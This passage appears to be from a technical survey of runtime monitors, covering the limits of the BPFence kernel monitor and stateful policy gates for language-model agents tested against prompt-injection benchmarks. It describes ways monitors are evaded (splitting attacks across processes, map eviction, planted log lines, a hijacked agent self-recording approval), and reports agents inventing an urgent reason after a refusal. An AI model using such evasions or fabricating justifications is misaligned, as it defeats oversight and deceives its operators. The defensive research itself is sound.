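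Every process has its own copy of the monitor state, so one process reading a key does not make another look suspicious. A policy can instead keep one copy for each container, a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest. When a process ends, BPFence clears its history, since Linux may reuse its process ID for an unrelated one. When a process starts a child, BPFence copies the parent's history to the child. Otherwise an attacker could read the key in one process and connect from a new one. Two cooperating processes that are already running can still divide an attack between them, because neither has the complete history.

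### What the fixed memory rules out

A historical predicate cannot store values from events or compare them. It can record that a process has read some file in a certain folder, but not which file. BPFence therefore cannot express the payee rule unless someone lists all the accounts in advance and gives each its own predicate. Deadline clauses can match values, as in the file example, but they require a later event rather than permit one.

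The bits also never return to 0 during the life of a process, so a historical predicate cannot express "not revoked since". It cannot distinguish one occurrence of an event from two either. BPFence updates the bits before it checks the prohibitions, so a policy that forbids a refund once a refund has happened would block the first refund. Adding a second predicate that depends on the first does not help, because the same refund sets both bits.

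BPFence has a separate clause for counting repeated events, which can detect, for example, 100 new processes within one second. An exact check would need the times of the last 99 process creations. BPFence stores only one counter and the start time of the current window, and it restarts the counter at the first event after the window expires. This takes thousands fewer bits but can miss a burst. Suppose a process starts one copy of itself at time 0, 60 more at 0.95 seconds and another 60 at 1.05 seconds. The counter reaches 61, restarts and reaches 60, so BPFence misses the 120 copies made within a tenth of a second.

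BPFence can also lose deadlines. If the map is full, the kernel discards the least recently used entry, and a violation of that entry's deadline is then missed. Galletta's correctness proof assumes that all open instances fit in the map. The published pseudocode has room for only one instance per process and clause. If a process opens file A and then file B, the entry for B replaces the entry for A, and closing B deletes the entry for B. The process can then leave A open without causing an alert.

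Discarding an entry has the opposite effect on rules about permission. If a monitor for the payee rule discarded an entry when its map was full, it would lose its record of a permitted account and wrongly block the next payment to it. A fixed-size table is therefore safer for permissions than for obligations, although it may interrupt legitimate work.

### Case studies and overhead

Galletta wrote policies for seven attack patterns:

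| Pattern | What the policy forbids or reports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in through a server program | After a server process starts a command shell, the shell executes programs, connects to the network or writes configuration files | Kill |
| Exhausting resources | More than 100 new processes in one second, or more than 50 new connections in ten seconds | Alert |
| Leaks between containers | Reading from a more sensitive container or writing to a less sensitive one | Deny |
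| Stealing data | Connecting to the network after reading a sensitive file | Deny |
| Spreading through SSH | Executing a program after reading a key and connecting to port 22 | Kill |
| Staying on the machine | After starting a shell, scheduling tasks or changing the password file | Kill |
| Tampering with protected files | Writing to them from an unauthorised process | Deny |

The policy against stealing data is essentially the file rule with a network connection in place of Send. The policy against staying on the machine also has a deadline clause, which raises an alert if a process keeps a file open for more than 30 seconds.

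Galletta tested each policy with one program that imitated the attack and one that did similar but legitimate operations. BPFence responded correctly to all seven attacks and interfered with none of the legitimate programs. These tests confirm that the policies work as written, but seven harmless programs are too few to estimate how often ordinary software would trigger a false alarm. For six other policies, the attacks were public exploits of real kernel vulnerabilities, since fixed.

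Galletta also rewrote four rules from Falco and Tetragon, two widely used Linux security tools. A Falco rule about reading sensitive files shrank from about 35 lines to 16, and a Tetragon rule about loading kernel modules shrank from about 50 to 7. The new versions block operations that the originals only report. Galletta then added policies that depend on earlier events, such as one that denies access to passwords and keys after a process has started a shell. Falco cannot express this policy because it evaluates each event separately.

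The time measurements come from a laptop running a test program that repeatedly opened and closed a file. Without a monitor, each operation took 1,318 nanoseconds. A policy with one prohibition added 240 nanoseconds (18.2%), and one with 20 prohibitions added 295 (22.4%). Each historical predicate added about 19 nanoseconds, more than an additional prohibition, because it requires a lookup in a map. With ten historical predicates, the total overhead was 432 nanoseconds (32.8%).

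Most of the basic overhead comes from finding the file's full path, not from remembering past events. Finding the path takes about 169 of the 240 nanoseconds, as long as looking up nine historical predicates. When the policy did not need the path, the overhead fell to 71 nanoseconds (5.4%).

The effect on a complete application was smaller. The web server nginx handled 155,798 requests per second without BPFence and 147,223 with a policy that combined the rules against server break-ins and SSH attacks, a reduction of 5.5%. The test included no attacks, so the monitor checked every relevant operation but never had to respond.

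## What the checker can observe and what it can stop

To enforce the payee rule, a monitor has to compare account numbers. If its log contains only the word "transfer", it cannot do this, even with more memory. A monitor may also be unable to prevent an event that it observes in full detail, such as a clock tick or someone else's decision.

### The observation map

An *observation map*, obs, gives the record that the checker receives for each event. For a history, it gives the records in order:

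obs(e₁…eₙ) = obs(e₁)…obs(eₙ)

A log that leaves out details gives several events the same record, such as obs(Pay A17) = obs(Pay C88) = transfer.

Other events are hidden altogether. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, distinguishes two cases. If the log contains a blank entry for each hidden event, the checker can still count steps, and the blank may give information. In one of Bollig's examples, a system produces the signal p at every step except the one at which a hidden error occurs, so a blank in place of p reveals the error. If the log omits hidden events, the checker cannot count them.

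An observation map can also apply to the whole history. For example, a memoryless check receives only the last event, so obs(e₁…eₙ) = eₙ.

### Why memory cannot replace a missing record

*Suppose that a system can produce two histories h and h′ with obs(h) = obs(h′), and that only one of them is a bad prefix. Then no check that receives only the observations is exact, however much it remembers.*

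The most a check can remember is the complete sequence of records it has received, so its verdict is a function F of that sequence. Since the two sequences are equal, F(obs(h)) = F(obs(h′)). But the correct verdicts differ, so F is wrong about one of the histories. ∎

Randomizing the checker's decision does not help because, as with memoryless checks, the chance of a false alarm on one history and the chance of a miss on the other add up to 1.

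Conversely, if possible histories with the same observations always have the same verdict, an exact check can return that verdict. The records then contain enough information, but the check may still need unlimited memory or a computation that no program can perform.

*Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (Buono, 2026) proves the limit for machines of any power and shows that it is independent of the usual limits on computation. Suppose a checker receives only the count of each event in a finished trace, not the order of the events. It can determine whether refunds outnumber sales, which no finite automaton reading the events one by one can do. But it cannot distinguish "Send, FileRead" from "FileRead, Send", which a checker that receives the events in order can do with one bit of memory.

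Dividing the record between checkers can have the same effect. If one checker receives only the file reads and another only the messages, neither can enforce the file rule alone. They can enforce it together if the first notifies the second when a read has occurred.

### A log without payees

Suppose that the log records lookups and transfers but no account numbers, and that the rule is "pay only a payee that an earlier lookup returned":

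| What happened | What the log contains | Correct verdict on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup returns A17, then the program pays A17 | lookup, transfer | allow |
| A lookup returns A17, then the program pays C88 | lookup, transfer | block |

A check that allows the transfer misses the second payment, and a check that blocks the transfer stops the first payment. Storing the whole log would not help, because the two logs are identical.

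The checker needs the account numbers in both the lookup and transfer records, or at least some way to compare them. If only the transfer record included the payee, the log "lookup, transfer to A17" would be the same whether the lookup returned A17 or B52. Replacing each number with a fixed pseudonym would work, because the rule depends only on whether two numbers are equal. Each transfer record could instead include a reliable bit that indicates whether an earlier lookup returned the payee, but another component would then have to keep the list of returned accounts.

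Missing timestamps cause the same problem. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that consent must be given within the 24 hours before an export. On a log they wrote for the test, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one 48 hours after it. Without timestamps, a checker couldn't distinguish the two exports, because both come after consent.

The theorem applies only to histories the system can produce. If the payment software lets a program pay only accounts that earlier lookups returned, the second history in the table is impossible. The log without payees is then sufficient, but only because the software already enforces the rule.

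### Tracking every possible state

When the log is ambiguous, a checker can keep the set B of all automaton states that are consistent with it. At the start, B = {q₀}. When a record o arrives, the new set is:

B′ = { δ(q, e) : q ∈ B and obs(e) = o }

B is always the set of states that the automaton could have reached through a history that produces the observed records. This is true at the start, and each update keeps it true by following, from every state that was possible before, every event that could have produced the new record. If the log omits some events, the checker must also add every state those events could reach.

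Take the file rule with a log that writes "read" for both secret and harmless files. After "read", B = {q₀, q₁}, because the file may or may not have been secret. If the program now proposes a Send, the possible next states are q₀, where the rule is intact, and q_F, where it is broken. The designer has two options:

- *Alarm if any possible state is bad.* The check blocks the Send. It never misses a violation, but it stops harmless messages.
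- *Alarm only if all possible states are bad.* The check allows the Send. It never raises a false alarm, but it misses violations.

Both options are crude in this example. The first becomes "never send after reading any file", so one harmless read blocks all messages for the rest of the run. The second never blocks anything, because every "read" could have been harmless. The same choice arises when a monitor has too little memory, but adding memory would remove those errors. Here, only a record that distinguishes harmless reads from others would remove them.

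The first option blocks an event only when some history consistent with the log would break the rule if the event went ahead. Any check that relies on this log and never misses a violation must therefore block every event that the first option blocks.

A third approach is to report the uncertainty. Bollig's monitors output "true" if every execution consistent with the observations satisfies the property, "false" if every one violates it, and "?" otherwise. A gate still needs a rule for handling "?", such as asking a person with access to more information.

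As with nondeterministic automata, a table with one row for each set of states may need up to 2ⁿ rows, where n is the number of states in the original automaton. *State Complexity of Projection on Languages Recognized by Permutation Automata* (Hoffmann, 2021) gives the exact worst case when the log omits some events: 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ − 1 states, where m is the number of states that a hidden event enters or leaves, not counting events that leave the state unchanged. For n = 10 and m = 2, that is 767 states. But n states are enough if the order of events never affects which state the automaton reaches, as in a simple count of failures.

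A live monitor does not need the table, only one bit per automaton state, or ten bits for n = 10.

### What assumptions about the system add

Knowing how the system behaves can shrink the set of possible states. Suppose an "audit" entry appears immediately after every read of a secret file and at no other time. After "read, audit", the only possible state is q₁, so both options block the next Send. After "read, compute", the only possible state is q₀, so both allow it. The check is now exact, even though the "read" entry still doesn't show whether the file was secret.

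Bollig uses such knowledge by combining the rule's automaton with a model of the system and tracking sets of combined states. The result depends on the model. If the audit service fails after the program reads a secret file, the monitor wrongly classifies the file as harmless and allows the message.

Evidence of a hidden event may also arrive late. Bollig considers monitors that must detect a hidden fault within D steps and never raise a false alarm. Such a monitor exists if and only if, D steps after any fault, the observations always rule out a run without a fault. Given a finite model of the system, an algorithm can test this condition in time polynomial in the size of the model and D. In one of Bollig's examples, a warning signal follows every fault, but the wait has no upper limit, so no value of D is large enough. If the monitor has to stop an irreversible action, even a one-step delay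 is too long.

The same approach works for uncertain numbers and times. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) describes a monitor that represents missing or imprecise inputs as formulas and solves them as more observations arrive. The formulas can keep growing, but for some kinds of data, including Boolean values, the monitor can simplify them enough to run in constant memory without losing any conclusions. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) also allows for uncertainty about when an event occurred. In its experiments, assumptions about the system let the monitor reach verdicts earlier and check properties that involve unobservable events.

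### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

A monitor that records every event accurately may still be unable to enforce a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin and colleagues, compares two rules about time, treating clock ticks and failures as events a monitor can only observe and all other events as ones it can prevent.

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
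- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

The monitor can enforce the first rule by counting ticks after a failure and blocking logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce the second, because the fourth tick after an unanswered request breaks the rule and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. Schneider's limit on waiting times is unenforceable for the same reason.

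Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can enforce a property exactly if and only if three conditions hold:

1. It is a safety property, and no event that the monitor can only observe ever completes a bad prefix.
2. A program can decide whether a finite history can still be part of a permitted trace.
3. The property permits the empty trace.

The first condition is easy to test with a deterministic finite automaton. The designer looks for a reachable, permitted state from which an unpreventable event leads to a violation. The problem is PSPACE-complete with a nondeterministic automaton, so known algorithms may need exponential time. With a pushdown automaton, which adds an unlimited stack, no algorithm can decide in general whether a monitor can enforce the property.

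Some rules are enforceable only if the monitor can prevent one particular kind of event. In another example from the same paper, after a failure, a program must undo its earlier steps in reverse order before it may continue. The monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures. If it can only observe them, a second failure may break the rule while the program is still undoing its steps.

For a language-model agent, a gate can usually block the agent's own tool calls but not the arrival of an email or an administrator's change to someone's permissions. The gate therefore cannot enforce the rule "No untrusted email arrives after the agent has read a secret file", because it cannot stop the email. It can enforce "The agent sends nothing after it has received an untrusted email and read a secret file" by blocking the send, provided that the log identifies both earlier events.

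Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish preventing an event from causing one. A monitor may be able to block an email but not write one, or add a delay but not remove one. If the monitor in the deadline example could make deliveries itself, it could meet the deadline, but it might duplicate a delivery the program was about to make.

An operator can also prevent an event without being able to observe it, for example by switching off a tool in advance when the log does not record its use. Suppose a program may use either of two tools but not both, and the log records the use of neither. Switching off either tool enforces the rule, but neither choice is the least restrictive, because each permits something that the other forbids. The operator cannot leave both tools on and switch one off after the program uses the other, because the operator would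 not know when that happened.

*Supervisory control* theory, which studies how to restrict a machine's behaviour by disabling some of its events, combines the two limits. In *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) call two histories with the same observations *lookalikes*. They cite a standard theorem that a supervisor can produce a given behaviour, while always leaving the system able to finish a task, if and only if that behaviour is both *controllable* and *observable*. A behaviour is controllable if no event that the supervisor can't prevent leads outside it. It is observable, in essence, if an event permitted after one history is also permitted after every permitted lookalike that it can follow. Otherwise, as a lecture handout by Schmidt explains, the supervisor would have to enable and disable the same event after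 the same observations.

### Replaying recorded agent runs

Kekatos and colleagues examined how much of the information a checker needs is in existing agent logs. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly. The runs came from three benchmarks: AgentDojo; STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless on their own; and R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

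Five general rules each forbid one type of risky action unless an approval came earlier. The five types are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or configuration.

A script first converted the tool calls into events by searching the tools' names for keywords. The script is part of the observation map, and a mistake in it can matter as much as a mistake in a rule. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched tool names containing "slack". The monitor therefore counted 595 ordinary calls as approvals, which suppressed later alarms. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a related error, detection across AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of benign runs with an alarm fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

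The corrected results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo were:

| Type of task | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

At least one rule raised an alarm on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and on 36 of 123 benign runs. The benign sample is small, and the 95% interval for the benign alarm rate runs from 22.0% to 37.8%. There were only 24 benign banking runs, and the rules flagged 19 of them. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

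The monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. It may have recognised fewer attacks early than these figures suggest, because its rules react to types of action and a harmless step in the user's own task may have set off an early alarm.

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of the 483 attacks (71.8%). DejaVu, an independently developed monitoring program, flagged the same 347, and so did a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness. This agreement makes an error in the monitoring software unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an error in the script that supplied events to all the programs. STAC contains no benign runs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

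A rule about types of action cannot catch harmful content, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, because a list of typed actions does not contain that content. Most of the unsafe records in R-Judge involve harmful content of this kind. The rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

### Approvals that never happened

The general rules have the form "risky action and no earlier approval". None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an explicit approval, so the second condition is always true and the rule reduces to "risky action". A memoryless check with the same keywords would have given the same verdicts, so the 70.1% detection rate is not evidence that tracking history helps.

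Better logging could not have recovered these approvals, because the user never has an opportunity to give them. Each AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone. None of the 68 tools lets the user approve a proposed action. The alarms on benign runs were therefore correct under a literal reading of the rules, since the agent acted without a recorded approval. They count as false alarms because the actions were harmless.

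STAC includes several user messages per run, but approvals are still rare. A search of tool names found approvals in 6 of the 483 attacks. A broad search of the users' messages found approval language in 70 attacks, but only 3 of those had it before the harmful step, where it could have affected the verdict. In R-Judge, 2 of 571 records contain an explicit approval. None of the three benchmarks records real timestamps, so rules with deadlines or expiry times cannot be tested on them either.

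Kekatos and colleagues then examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The runs average 7.08 user messages each, and in 1,039 of them (52.5%) the user gives permission before the agent makes a change. As in AgentDojo, no tool is designed for approvals, so they appear only in the conversation. The comparison shows that agent runs can contain usable approvals if the user has a chance to respond. τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so the comparison cannot show how well the rules would detect them.

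### What a richer log makes possible

Kekatos and colleagues also measured what each additional kind of information contributes, using the GPT-4o banking runs. This comparison uses a single rule about moving money instead of all five rules together:

| What the log contains | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the payee and earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
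| Also which lookup returned each value | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | no data | no data |
| Also times and system states | no data | no data |

The first two rows repeat the earlier comparison of an action rule with a history rule. There were only 25 benign runs, so the 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate are wide, from 26.7% to 62.9% without the history and from 11.5% to 43.4% with it. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because across 22 models, the history reduced false alarms on banking tasks for 20 and left them unchanged for 2.

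A similar rule for email flags only recipients who do not appear in earlier directory data. On the GPT-4o workspace runs, it reduced alarms on benign runs from 7 of 46 (15.2%) to 5 of 46 (10.9%), but detection also fell from 42.5% to 39.2%. Over 1,376 benign workspace runs from all models, it removed 37 alarms.

The third row of the table matters only when someone tampers with the record. If untrusted input can write to the record, the monitor can be misled. In the case that Kekatos and colleagues tested, binding each value to the lookup that produced it fixed this problem. The fix did not change detection or false alarms on the original runs, so a test without an adversary would not have shown that it was needed.

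To make rules about the past testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

- *The action:* actor, tool, action, object and recipient.
- *The origin of the data:* source and trust domain, which indicates how far to trust that source.
- *Permission and context:* approval identifier and session identifier.
- *Time and effect:* timestamp, state before and state after.

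Existing benchmarks record the tool and action, but the recipient or payee is available in only 38.8% of AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of STAC attacks and 5.8% of R-Judge records. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the missing fields would be easy to record, because the software that runs the benchmark has the information when the agent calls a tool. An approval field would stay empty in a benchmark that gives the user no chance to approve anything.

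The twelve fields cover the rules in the study, but no fixed list is enough for every rule. A log is adequate for a rule only if it distinguishes every two possible histories that get different verdicts under that rule, by the theorem about lookalike histories. Checking the file rule requires very few of these fields, while checking a rule against harmful advice requires the message text, which none of them contains.

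The study only replayed recordings, so it measured alarms, not prevented attacks. An alarm on a benign run suggests that a gate would have interfered, but the agent might still have found another way to complete the task. Likewise, an attacked agent might have found another way to cause harm after a gate blocked its call. Observing how an agent responds to a blocked call requires a monitor that acts during the run.

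## Stateful policy checkers for language-model agents

A gate that enforces rules about past tool calls must keep a record between calls. Researchers have built several such gates for language-model agents since late 2025, and one of the main differences between them is the form of this record. Sapien keeps automaton states and stored values, ContrAgent keeps formulas and counters, Agent-C keeps the whole trace, and MENTOR keeps a graph position and recorded facts.

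### Sapien: automaton states paired with values

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine, developed largely at Google, that uses a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, a separate language model, the *policy generator*, writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It receives no emails, web pages or other outside text at this stage, so an attacker cannot influence it.

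The policy is a regular expression over tool calls. It can require one call to follow another, allow a choice or repetition, or let two sequences interleave in any order. It can also restrict a call's arguments and store its arguments and result in a variable for later checks. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying, requires the vendor to be Acme, and checks the amount against the list.

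Sapien compiles the expression into a nondeterministic automaton. Two paths to the same automaton state may have stored different values, so the engine tracks a set of *configurations*, each made up of an automaton state and the values stored on the way there. It allows a call if at least one configuration has a transition for that call whose conditions hold. When the call returns, the engine advances every configuration that permitted it and discards the rest.

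Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounting department and to answer a question from Bob. Each subtask consists of a search of the inbox followed by an action. In the state (Lᵢ, Rⱼ), the agent has completed i steps of the invoice subtask and j steps of the reply. The variables `inv` and `bob` store the search results for the two subtasks:

| Tool call | Configurations afterwards |
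|---|---|
| (start) | (L₀, R₀), nothing stored |
| Search for "Bob", call c₁ | (L₁, R₀) with inv = c₁; (L₀, R₁) with bob = c₁ |
| Search for "Acme", call c₂ | (L₁, R₁) with inv = c₁, bob = c₂; (L₁, R₁) with inv = c₂, bob = c₁ |
| Forward email 9 | (L₂, R₁) with inv = c₂, bob = c₁ |
| Reply to email 7 | (L₂, R₂) with inv = c₂, bob = c₁ |

The policy does not restrict the search terms, because an agent might look for the invoice with either "Acme" or "invoice". The first search could therefore belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps a configuration for each. After the second search, the two configurations have the same automaton state but swapped stored results. Email 9 counts as an Acme invoice only if `inv` holds the results of the second search, so forwarding it eliminates the other configuration. Sapien then checks the reply against the results of the first search.

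The number of configurations can grow quickly, because k searches can be assigned to k subtasks of this kind in k! ways, or 120 for k = 5. Stored values can grow too, because a variable inside a repetition holds a list of every matching call. As with the payee rule, no fixed amount of memory is enough.

For some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the calls the agent will need are not known in advance. The policy then contains a *hole*. Once the agent has fetched the list, Sapien passes its text to the policy generator, which writes a further policy to fill the hole. The prototype then recompiles the automaton and replays the recorded calls to reconstruct the configurations, so it must keep the call history as well.

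### ContrAgent: a formula that changes with each event

ContrAgent, a monitor built by Xiao and colleagues, stores what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Each of its rules, or *contracts*, pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. ContrAgent keeps one formula for the assumption and one for the guarantee, and uses progression to rewrite both after every event.

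The guarantee "an approval must occur, no refund may precede it, and no refund may exceed $42" reduces to the limit on the amount once the approval has occurred. If the agent then proposes a refund of $50, the remaining formula becomes false and ContrAgent blocks the call.

Counts and totals are stored outside the formulas. For a limit of 100 payments, a counter holds the number of payments so far, and the formula uses only whether that number is at most 100. The automaton therefore stays small, and a higher limit only requires more bits for the counter. The time for each check depends on the contracts, not the length of the trace. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds.

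*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a related design that stores the results of successful tool calls in a table with fixed fields. Before each call that would change something, a gate checks the call against these fields. The gate can block the agent from cancelling a reservation when the policy forbids it, even if the agent overlooks the reservation record it retrieved earlier in its long transcript.

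### Agent-C: the whole trace and a constraint solver

Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), stores every tool call instead of summarising the past. Each record contains the call's arguments, its output and selected facts about the tools' data at that moment. When the agent proposes a call a after a trace τ, Agent-C translates the policy and the extended trace τa into logical formulas. It then uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to check whether some continuation of τa complies with the policy. If none exists, τa is a bad prefix, and the agent has to generate a different call.

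One rule for an online shop lets the agent look up an order only after identifying the customer. The trace must contain an earlier search by the customer's email address, and the customer number it returned must match the owner of the order. The trace might not show who owns the order, so Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database. Such a lookup can replace memory when the database still holds the relevant fact.

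Kamath and colleagues also address the lack of recorded approvals in agent logs by adding a tool, `action_confirmed`, whose only function is to record the user's consent in the trace. But if the agent itself calls this tool, a hijacked agent could record consent that the user never gave.

### MENTOR: a graph with suggested next steps

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) derives a checker from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Language models translate the manual into temporal formulas and constraints on arguments. MENTOR uses the formulas to compute a finite graph in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. Each position in the graph stands for the requirements that are still open.

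A call is unsafe if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. Analyzing the graph can therefore reveal dead ends that monitoring each rule separately would miss. It also identifies calls that bring the task closer to completion. When MENTOR blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one.

The agent ends a task by calling `done`, and MENTOR rejects that call while a duty is unmet. This turns the liveness property "the agent eventually books the trip" into the safety property "no `done` before the booking". MENTOR still cannot force the agent to book the trip, and on one benchmark it stops rejecting `done` after 25 tool calls.

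The checker stores values from the history separately for each person, order or route. In one example, the manual forbids business class on short flights without an urgent reason. Agents without a checker often tried to book it, received a rejection and then invented a reason. MENTOR records at the start whether the user gave an urgent reason, so an invented reason in a later call does not satisfy the check.

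### Refused calls, shared budgets and planted data

The designer of a gate has to decide whether refused calls should affect later checks. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) considers the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request". If the monitor records attempts, a blocked request still violates the rule, and the monitor then rejects harmless requests too. Resetting the monitor after each refusal does not solve this, because it can erase approvals and revocations that later checks need. A gate can instead check each new request using only the completed actions, and keep refused attempts in a separate audit log. Sapien and ContrAgent both leave refused calls out of the state they use for later checks.

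When several agents work at once, a checker's stored state may be out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from a rule that caps each transfer at 10 credits. That rule needs no memory, but a cap on the total requires the gate to keep a record of earlier transfers. If 10 credits remain and two agents each propose a transfer of 8, both transfers pass when the gate checks them before recording either. The gate must therefore check and update the total in one indivisible step. Agent-C avoids the issue by assuming that no other process changes the data it reads.

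An attacker may also plant false values in a checker's record. In banking replays by Kekatos and colleagues, a single planted line defeated a naive check of where a payee came from in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They countered this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it.

### Sapien against a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. They assumed that an attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of calls that the policy permits would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker can fool any language model that reads untrusted text during the run. They relied only on the model that writes the initial policy, and later policies based on clean text, to behave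 correctly.

For comparison, they used an allowlist that permits or forbids each tool for the whole task:

| Test | Attack instances | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon subset, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These are worst-case figures. An agent without a policy scores 0% by definition, although a real model would ignore many of the planted instructions. The allowlist does especially badly on Toolathlon because Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that use the tools and data the user's task requires. An allowlist cannot forbid those tools without preventing the task.

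Sapien had little effect on how many ordinary tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy, depending on the model. On the Toolathlon subset, they completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. But agents sometimes struggled to recover from a refusal. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

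The main drawback is that tasks take longer. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the allowlist and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, where tasks are short, the average was 66–144 seconds with Sapien and 12–62 without a policy. Writing the policy accounts for most of the difference. Tracking configurations and testing ordinary conditions took less than a millisecond per step.

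### ContrAgent and Agent-C on written procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, in which an agent must follow the procedures of a bank, a library or another organisation. Some tasks are permitted under the procedures and others are forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

| Condition | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
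|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the model judge also prevented most forbidden actions, but they caused many permitted tasks to fail. The gap between prompting and ContrAgent grew with the number of constraints. For tasks with ten or more, success on permitted tasks was 18% with prompting and 100% with ContrAgent. With a weaker model, the safety of the prompted agent fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, because a gate cannot make the agent more capable.

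Two of the three authors, including the first, list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, the company whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent. The test also favours a rule-based checker, because Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the same procedures that define which tasks are forbidden. The results therefore show what a checker can do when its rules are nearly right.

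In a second, less favourable test in the same work, Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs through the contracts, which detected 75.1% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts detected 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from the library, not to misread events. These detection rates are hard to reconcile with 98% safety in the live test, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which tasks the test includes.

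Kamath and colleagues report that agents using Agent-C complied with the policy in 100% of runs on τ-bench. This follows from the design, since Agent-C executes only calls that pass the policy check. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy is more informative. In the retail tasks, Agent-C raised this share from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5% to 53.3% for the much weaker Qwen3-32B. It also increased Qwen3-32B's running time, averaged over the retail and airline tasks, from 333 to 480 seconds per task.

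### How much of the gain comes from memory

The allowlist ignores a call's arguments as well as its history, so Sapien's advantage over it does not measure the value of memory alone. In the Acme example, a check without memory could reject any other vendor. Only the order of the calls and the comparison with the invoice list require a record of the past. The allowlist also came from a single call to a language model, while Sapien's generator made a second call to correct its draft. A fair test would compare Sapien with a version that keeps its fixed argument conditions but removes the ordering conditions and stored values. Tiffany and colleagues report no such ablation.

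In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) removed the memory from a monitor that tracks which files an agent built from which data. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then proposes to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the report's origin shows the violation.

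The full monitor detected 86.2% of such cumulative violations and 95.0% of violations visible in the call itself. Its detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 60.0% without the links between files and their sources, and to 20.0% without any accumulated state. This drop is the clearest evidence that memory improves detection of cumulative violations. But Hossain and colleagues chose these cases because they depend on earlier events, so the ablation does not show how common they are.

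*LEANGUARD* examined the forbidden calls that unguarded agents made on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Of 33 calls that changed something, 17 broke a rule about earlier events, 14 broke a rule about the current state, and 3 broke a simple prohibition (one call is counted twice). A checker would therefore need history to catch about half of these calls.

Anand and colleagues found a similar need for stored values when they tested an agent on patient registration. The agent had to look up details such as a patient's insurance status and enter them in a form. Without a guard, a Qwen3 agent made entries that did not match its lookups in 68% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successful. With MENTOR, which compares the entries with the lookups, none of the successful runs had this error.

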